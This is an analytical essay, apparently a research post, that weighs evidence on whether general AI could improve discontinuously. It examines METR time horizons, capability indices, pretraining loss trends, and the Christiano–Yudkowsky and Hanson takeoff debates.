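Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not include what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the examples, using a broad capability index that Anthropic calls AECI:

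| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss by changing how they organise training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example of the first problem. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable.

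Ivanov also estimated how much models improve in ways that loss does not measure. Using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a broad capability index from its perplexity and release date. At equal perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points per year of release date, while the best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Without any improvement in text prediction, scores therefore still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, although the plausible range is 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

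In Go, a program that wins more games is better by definition. General AI has a single exact objective only in pretraining, and developers must choose many different rewards for the rest of training.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks helps elsewhere

General AI would need cheap verification less if practice on checkable tasks also improved work that no program can mark.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models with extra training for reasoning. Most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some general abilities, but copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas.

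The leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this result supports the idea that skill transfers between subjects. But many of the tests outside mathematics, such as science questions and programming, also have answers that a program can check. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for transfer between checkable subjects than for transfer to open-ended work.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a better test of office work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, and experts compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The experts rated the work of GPT-4o, from May 2024, as good as or better than the person's in about 12% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 48% in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 reached 71% that December. Models improved quickly at work that has no automatic check.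 Transfer isn't necessarily the reason, since developers also train models on office tasks directly. Each task came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, so a person had already decided what needed doing.

Models do worse when they have to decide that for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this lag may not be permanent.

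### Turning judgement into a score

Developers can also try to make more work checkable by writing grading criteria and rewarding a model for meeting them. For a letter explaining a new medicine to a patient, a doctor might set the criteria at three points for stating the right dose, two for warning about alcohol and one for avoiding jargon. A second model checks each letter against the criteria, and the total score becomes the reward.

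In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on medical questions. It scored about 30% better on a health benchmark than a model rewarded by a judge that gave one overall mark. Separate questions leave the judge less room for error, but they do not remove the problem that led DeepSeek to limit its use of learned judges. A model could meet every criterion and still write a letter that frightens the patient if the criteria left out tone.

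Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, went further and scored individual steps of an answer. In mathematics, a common way to score a step is to have a model finish the solution several times from that point and check whether it reaches the right answer. For qualities such as how engaging an explanation is, they replaced that check with ratings from a language model, which they had first adjusted to match a few human ratings. A step counted as good if the model rated most of the answers completed from it as good.

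One such scorer, trained on a mixture of mathematics, human values and tutoring, improved results on every goal measured, so checkable and subjective tasks can share a training method. Searching among possible next steps helped most where answers were checkable. Training the model itself helped more for the subjective goals, where the scores were noisier.

### Practice environments for office work

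Much office work consists of actions such as sending emails, booking travel and changing records. Developers let models practise these actions in environments, which are copies of websites and business software where a program can check whether the model changed the right record. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) describes start-ups rushing to sell these environments. It cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year.

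Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, use the example of an AI that buys goods for a company. It must find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay, and confirm delivery. If each step works with probability *δ*, the chance that all *k* steps work is

*P* = *δ*ᵏ

If a purchase takes six steps and each works 90% of the time, the purchase succeeds 53% of the time. If each step works 80% of the time, it succeeds 26% of the time. For an AI to succeed in half of all 100-step tasks, each step would have to work 99.3% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the AI never tries again, so a model that detects and retries failed steps can do much better.

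Ding and Wang, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, blame much of the difficulty on websites that change their results between visits. They recommend training on real commercial platforms, where a cleared payment or a delivered order independently confirms success. Alibaba runs such platforms, so it would benefit if others agreed. Confirmation can also be slow, since a factory may take weeks to deliver an order.

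A simulated office runs faster than a real one, but like a driving simulator, it is limited by how realistically it models people. It can easily check whether a model sent an invoice, but it needs a realistic model of customers to predict how an annoyed one will reply. General AI therefore partly has the property of easy verification. The range of work that can be easily checked grows every year, but coverage is uneven and weakest for deciding what is worth doing.

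### METR's time horizons

General AI has no equivalent of the single score that protein researchers used for two decades. METR's time horizon comes closest. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon and an *s* of 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

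The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

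Horizons had been growing faster for some time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a long-run doubling time of about 210 days, falling to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Companies did expand it, but there was no very large jump in progress.

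Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings, which would have taken 2.7 years at the long-run rate. It took about 1.7 years, so AI was roughly one year ahead of the old trend by November 2026. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

Single models have sometimes seemed to leap ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, but considered that much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). However, METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to test the model properly. Even if the horizon was 12 hours, the increase was equal to less than nine months of progress at the long-run rate. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to Cotra's original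 forecast, although it came from different tasks.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. Some apparent jumps in time horizon may come from ranges where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

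### How far the horizon applies outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine benchmarks outside its own set. Many of the horizons in programming and reasoning were an hour or more. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about two minutes, perhaps partly because the models had poor tools. Horizons in mathematics contests had grown about fiftyfold in nine months, while Tesla's self-driving software had improved about sixfold in three years.

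The order roughly fits the four-property argument, since contest answers are easy to check, unlike driving. But these horizons are less reliable than METR's own because many of the human times were estimates.

Horizons are also shorter for real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to messier tasks in real workplaces. The comparison shows that a horizon measured on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to everything else a general model might do. It does not prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because it mixes different kinds of work.

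### New benchmarks as small fields

Scores on individual tests can rise far more abruptly than time horizons. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like worlds that come without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the worlds, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

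A new benchmark resembles computer Go before DeepMind took it up. It has an exact score and instant marking, and almost nobody has worked on it yet. ARC-AGI-3 is even a set of simulators. Once a benchmark becomes well known, rich companies can practise on similar problems and make the easy gains within months. Astra's score supports this explanation. It rose from 70.3% to 100% when testers used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly a third of the score depended on the setup.

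Simple arithmetic explains some of the rise too. Epoch AI puts results from different tests on one scale with a formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose every question on a test is equally hard, and a model's ability improves in equal steps, so that *a*(*θ* − *b*) takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Its score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps look like leaps of 38 points each, although ability rose by the same amount in every step. Test designers choose questions that current models fail, so models start at the bottom of this curve on nearly every new benchmark.

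These two causes are hard to separate, but they have different effects on a broad index. If scores rise only because steady progress has reached the steep part of the curve, the index should stay on trend. If a company has worked mainly on one test, its model should score higher on that test than its other results would predict. Nobody has published such a comparison for ARC-AGI-3, and eight months of scores are too few to tell how many years early its rise came.

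General AI has many public benchmarks, but few last long. METR had to add longer tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of its test. The broad indices last longer because they replace old tests with new ones, but this makes it harder to compare models several years apart. General AI therefore partly meets the requirement for a fixed public benchmark.

### Breaks in the broad measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one number, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. It can estimate a model's level even if nobody has run every test on that model, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, and Anthropic has used a version that adds its own internal tests. Four series now show progress speeding up:

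| Measure | Change | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | Long-run trend to November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Capabilities at Anthropic | Since October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | From February 2026 | 7.1 times |

Epoch AI links the first change to reasoning models and to more reinforcement learning. It later tried eight kinds of curve and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, generally predicted new results best. But several changes, including more computation per question, came within a few months of each other, so the data can't show which mattered most.

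The step from GPT-4o to o1 shows how large the one-off part was. Both models have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year, and the pace before 2024 was about half that. If the two indices use similar scales, the step equals about one to two years of progress. Since o1 came about four months after GPT-4o, it would be roughly six months to a year and a half ahead of the trend. No other release with published scores shows a clearly larger break on a broad capability index.

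Claude Mythos, Anthropic's 2026 model with restricted access, may have made such a jump. Todd asked whether it had broken even the faster trend since 2024, but Epoch AI had not published an official score at the time. Anthropic's newer internal models may be further ahead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, describes an unreleased November model with a much lower loss than earlier models and a significantly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. A lead on a company's own chart is good evidence of rapid progress, but outsiders have little chance to check the size of the jump.

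The table's figure for Anthropic has a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that research done by AI probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

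If general AI steadily progressed at twice its old pace, it would gain one extra year of progress each year, so it would need a decade to get ten years ahead of its old trend, the lead AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. It could get there sooner only if the pace kept rising.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss could reach that distance much sooner. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The nine months to November therefore brought 5.3 years of progress at the old rate, which puts OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend. If the new rate continued, the lead would pass ten years in autumn 2027. The gain would be spread across many models, but Go's jump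 also took four versions and two years.

The old trend makes this lead look larger than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models, so its models improved a great deal while their text-prediction loss stayed nearly flat. The slow decade in protein prediction made AlphaFold's jump look larger in the same way.

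There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the scores correct for that. Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's results make that less likely to matter, because open models ranked much the same on code, web pages and other text.

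Even if the scores are right, loss measures how well a model predicts text. AI Impacts found that jumps were much more common in product features than in how well products did their main job. The Anthropic estimate suggests that the pace of capability improvement doubled over part of the same period, far less than a sevenfold increase. The two figures come from different companies, but they fit the idea that the most exact measure of general AI is also the most likely to exaggerate a jump.

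### Spending on general AI

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centres, chips and networking was 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026, or about $250 billion a year if GDP is roughly $31 trillion. That is 15 to 75 times the rough total cost of all the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which took half a century to build. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Todd puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

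General AI is unlike computer Go or protein prediction by any measure of people, money or computing power. One or two people wrote most Go programs, and leading academic groups in protein prediction trained on about four graphics processors.

But much of the money pays for serving customers, and a single training run costs far less than these totals suggest. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 69 million hours on a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Repeating AlphaFold 2's final run would have cost at most $200,000, so the 10²⁶-calculation run would cost at least 700 times as much.

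Spending is also uneven within general AI. Companies have worked hard on mathematics and programming, and far less on getting models to design useful tests or judge philosophical arguments. Those tasks could still be small, neglected areas of a large field, as ARC-AGI-3 was at its launch. But they lack the easy checks that let newcomers make fast progress on ARC-AGI-3.

### A verdict on each property

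| Property | In general AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precise objective | Partly present | Exact for predicting text, but not for being useful |
| Cheap simulation or verification | Partly present | Strong in mathematics and code, weak in work that needs judgement |
| Fixed public benchmark | Partly present | Many exact tests, but models outgrow them within months or a few years |
| Small field with modest investment | Absent | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |

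The second premise is therefore too strong. The fourth property is the only one that general AI clearly lacks, and AI has already advanced quickly without it in weather forecasting and mathematics. A more accurate premise would be that general AI has the first three properties for some of its tasks, and that developers are working to extend the second to more of them. If they succeeded with office work or research judgement, Go and protein folding would become better guides to how suddenly AI could improve at those tasks.

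## Whether a new method could make general AI a small field again

General AI is a large, well-funded field today, but a new method could make it small again. If somebody found a different way to build general AI, nobody would have spent much on that method yet, however much companies had spent on language models. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this possibility in September 2021.

### Christiano's argument from investment

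Christiano argued that people can improve something faster if nobody has spent much on it. He thought AI jumped ahead in Go because the work had passed from single programmers to a large laboratory. He expected general AI to be different because it is worth so much money that many people will work on it and make the easy improvements as soon as they become possible. In the transcript that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, he argued that anyone hoping to leap ahead would have to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

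A week later, in the discussion with Cotra, Christiano described progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars as "a long slog". He thought big jumps happen in fields where few people work, which are usually fields that matter little (Christiano and colleagues). He still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

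Part of Christiano's argument is a forecast that investment in AI would rise rapidly, and so far it has. In 2021 he guessed that AI research cost about $10 billion a year. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn enough to attract the investment Christiano expected, because he thought regulation would keep it out of much of the economy. Spending on AI data centres, chips and networking is now about $250 billion a year. That covers much more than research, but the growth is closer to Christiano's forecast.

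### A toy model of spending

A simple model shows why the same effort could bring a jump in one field and hardly any change in another. Suppose performance rises by a fixed amount each time the total ever spent on a problem doubles:

*P* = *P*₀ + *g* × log₂(*S*/*S*₀)

Here *S*₀ is the total spent so far, *S* is the new total, *P*₀ and *P* are performance before and after, and *g* is the gain per doubling. The figures below are illustrative and assume *g* is 10 points.

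| | Neglected problem | Established industry |
|---|---|---|
| Spent so far | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| New spending | $9.9 million | $1 trillion |
| Rise in the total | 100 times | 2 times |
| Doublings | 6.6 | 1 |
| Gain | 66 points | 10 points |

If the newcomer had put its $9.9 million into the established industry, performance there would have risen by about a ten-thousandth of a point.

The model also converts spending into years of progress. If the total spent on the neglected problem used to double every three years, 6.6 doublings equal 20 years of progress, and a laboratory that completes them in two years is 18 years early. But if the industry's total normally doubles every year, a doubling in one year is on trend.

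The model roughly fits Go. If total spending rose a hundredfold, each doubling added about 490 of the 3,256 Elo points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and Grace attributed about half of the progress to hardware. The other half comes to 3,000 points over 30 years, which would take about six doublings, or a 70-fold rise in total effort. Such a rise is plausible for a field that began with a few amateurs. But nobody has measured the spending, and the calculation leaves out the neural networks DeepMind took from the rest of AI.

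Christiano conceded that a sudden rise in spending would weaken his argument. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, which is 3.3 doublings in the model. He also said that AI could take off faster if, in a jump like Go's, work on self-improving AI went from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years.

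### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky would reject the toy model's assumption that every doubling brings the same gain. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with little new technology, and he concluded from this that, in general, a system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have far less than 95% of the effect of one with all 20.

He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Suppose a million atoms split, and each generation splits 0.999 times as many atoms as the one before. After 10,000 generations, only about 45 atoms are splitting. If the multiplier is 1.001, about 22 billion are.

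Christiano agreed that nuclear weapons were close to an exception, but noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought the bomb would have needed several more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar. He also expected self-improving AI to develop gradually, with a system that could improve itself enormously in a month arriving years before one that could do so in a day.

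The chain reaction shows that a tiny change can have an enormous effect, but not that intelligence has a similar threshold. Yudkowsky relied on human evolution as evidence for that threshold. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, yet only humans build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in design can improve a great many abilities at once.

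Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could remain unmade. Companies do train AI to be useful, and they would make any easy improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

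This reply weakens the comparison but does not refute it. Companies can only make the improvements they have thought of, and a brain that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. Human evolution is good evidence that such a broad improvement is possible, but we can learn little from it about how long a rich industry would take to find one or how large the first gain would be.

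### A neglected corner of a rich industry

Yudkowsky was also willing to suppose that AI would attract enormous investment, but doubted that the money would go to the method that leads to general AI. An industry could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one approach and almost nothing on that method. Somebody could then spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. His example was the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane cost very little compared with the money spent on other ways to travel.

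Christiano answered that the first version of an invention is usually too weak to matter much. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed a lot of improvement before it was important, and flying became an industry while people made those improvements.

Later in the discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Rob Bensinger objected to using the history of inventions in this way. He argued that there either is or isn't an algorithm, very different from current ones, that can do science as well as people without enormous computing power. This is a fact about the physical world, and the usual impact of inventions can't change it. Bensinger is right that history doesn't determine whether such an algorithm exists, but it is a reasonable guide to how soon people would find one and how well their first attempt would work.

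### What counts as the field

Christiano's argument depends on what counts as AlphaGo's field. Go programming was a tiny field, but it was part of the crowded field of software, where companies were already spending billions on better products.

A commenter on the debate developed this into a general objection. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers started, but more were working on flight, which included balloons and airships. Similarly, if a small group built general AI with some unexpected "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say that Technology X was an uncrowded field, so no outcome would count against the theory.

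Christiano answered that the field should be defined by its task rather than its method. He would be surprised if a little-known technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. A new method usually starts worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice and invest in it before it catches up. An observer can then extend both trends to estimate when the new method will overtake the old one.

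This version of the claim is testable, and the evidence from weather forecasting is mixed. The first AI model to beat the best physical model was at most about two years ahead of the trend, which is not a large jump. But it came with little warning, and within three years AI models were about nine years ahead of the trend.

The commenter also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect reversed. Problems that allow many small, profitable improvements attract a lot of people, while few people can contribute to problems that need one large insight. On this account, a crowded field is a sign that small steps are working now, but it doesn't prevent a large one later.

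AlphaFold 2 was a harder case for Christiano because more researchers worked on protein structure prediction than on Go. He admitted that he did not know what the program was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. His own test was whether research produced something worth far more than it cost, and he would not be surprised by a tenfold return in a case picked for its success.

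It is still unclear whether AlphaFold 2 meets that test. Isomorphic Labs has raised about $2.6 billion, hundreds of times what AlphaFold 2's computing probably cost. But investors are paying for drugs the company hopes to develop, and the public had already paid billions for the training data.

### Whether one laboratory can pull far ahead

In a debate that began in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one laboratory could get far ahead of all the others in AI. Hanson thought AI needed different components for each field. If so, many companies would develop and sell them, and no laboratory could gain such a lead. When Yudkowsky pointed to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, Hanson said it looked like a one-time gain from being able to pass on knowledge through culture.

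After AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, Yudkowsky argued that progress in Go was evidence against Hanson's view. He said DeepMind's program was simpler than its predecessors and did not need a market for components. If others could not easily copy it, he thought the reason was Google's own chips or DeepMind's unusual skill at combining existing ideas.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero another of these tools and expected general AI to need many more.

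Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero's method would not be enough for general AI, since even Stratego needed a different one. But language models have since become much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the same model can write proofs, programs and legal briefs. The record favours Hanson on whether one laboratory can keep a long lead, since DeepSeek published its reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released the first one.

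A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested how a laboratory might still pull far ahead in a competitive industry. Companies may pursue a shallow kind of intelligence because they can sell it at every stage of development. A deeper kind might earn little until it was nearly finished, so few companies would work on it.

### A brain-like method from a small group

Steven Byrnes made a detailed case for something similar in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. Byrnes disagrees with them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

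1. Language models will not reach superintelligence, however large they become.
2. A very different method, which works more like the human brain, will.
3. A small group could develop this method while most of the industry works on language models.
4. Once the method does anything impressive, it will need very little further research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years.
5. The necessary computers already exist, so the group or a larger company can scale it up quickly.

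The fourth step matters most, because 30 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in a year. Byrnes thinks so little work would remain because many parts of the brain are essential to general intelligence, and an AI that lacked some of them would not look impressive. Investors would therefore see nothing worth funding until the work was almost complete. If he is right, there would be no early warning of the kind Christiano expects.

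Byrnes also challenges people who expect a slow transition to name the bottleneck that would slow it down. According to a passage quoted under *Foom & Doom 1*, the bottleneck must let early versions do impressive things while keeping them from reaching superintelligence. It must also be hard to remove. For example, if adding computing power easily improved ability, the bottleneck would have to be something else.

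His first step looks weaker than it did in 2025. Language models have kept improving, and a year after his essay, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that new methods mattered because they let progress continue after the old ones stopped benefiting much from extra scale. Language models still seem to benefit from it, so companies have less reason to switch. But none of this proves that language models will reach superintelligence.

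The method may not be entirely new. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* expects general AI to look like a language model with some extra parts. If so, the companies with the best language models would start far ahead of any small group. In a separate comment, a reader complains that Byrnes's more controversial claims rest only on his intuition. That is a fair criticism of his estimate of 30 person-years, since nobody has a record of similar projects to base it on.

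Timing is another difficulty. One sceptic pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another commenter thought that growth in computing power and research alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of success within ten years. The chance would be higher if a new method could build on language models.

Byrnes has a stronger case on the speed of scaling. ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* says that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that they could now give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain fairly quickly.

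AI agents that do research could also shorten the remaining work. If 10,000 agents were each as productive as a person, they could do 30 person-years of research in about 26 hours. But the largest companies own most of the chips and run the most agents. A small group might find the method but would probably need one of those companies to make full use of it.

In Stratego, a university team with a better method succeeded at low cost where DeepMind had fallen short, so a small group can get at least that far. But the team also had a fast, exact simulator of the game, and nobody has one for the real world.

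### How steeply a new method would have to improve

Extending the toy model to two methods shows how large a jump a new one could cause. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the old method has reached 100 points and gains 10 points a year. The new method has 0 points after $1 million of work, and a company then raises total spending on it to $10 billion, which is 13.3 doublings.

| New method's gain per doubling | Total spending needed to catch up | Points at $10 billion | Lead over the old method, in years of its progress |
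|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | $5.8 billion | 106 | 0.6 |
| 10 points | $1.0 billion | 133 | 3.3 |
| 20 points | $32 million | 266 | 16.6 |

Subtracting the time the company took to spend the money would shrink the lead. The same large sum could still produce a barely noticeable advance or one of more than ten years, depending on how steeply the new method improves with spending.

This partly reverses Christiano's argument. A rich industry has already taken most of the easy gains from its current method, but it can increase spending on a new one ten-thousandfold. AI companies could do this without raising their total budgets. Christiano conceded that a sudden rise in spending would matter, and such a rise is much more likely for one method than for the whole industry.

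Byrnes in effect expects a very steep curve. In one reply to his essay, the expected curve is gentler. Once AI matches top people, each tenfold increase in computing power would add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. Suppose a new AI is three standard deviations above the human average, which makes it as capable as the best person in a group of about 740. With a hundred times as much computing power, it would match the best person in about 30 million, so some people would still be as capable. Better algorithms could take it further, but finding them would require more research.

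### What a new method would still need

Even if almost nobody had worked on a method, its developers would need some of the other three properties to improve it quickly. A learning system needs an objective. People have built-in rewards such as pleasure, pain and curiosity, and they learn thousands of different jobs without a separate score for each. A brain-like AI might therefore be able to learn from a rougher objective than a Go program needs, but its developers would still have to write one that a computer could calculate.

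Fast simulation or verification would probably matter most. People learn from far fewer examples than current AI models do, so a brain-like method might need less practice. But a person still takes about 20 years to grow up. A simulator would have to run 365 times as fast as real life to give an AI 20 years of experience in 20 days. Developers can speed up practice that much for games and programming, but not for running a factory or winning over a difficult customer. They would also need quick experiments to find out which version of the method works, and a small group could not wait months for each result.

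A fixed public benchmark would be the method's least important requirement, because developers can test a system privately. Public tests would still help a small group, which could try its program on ARC-AGI-3 without paying to design its own test. If the group published a high score, larger companies would soon start working on the same method, and the field would not stay small.
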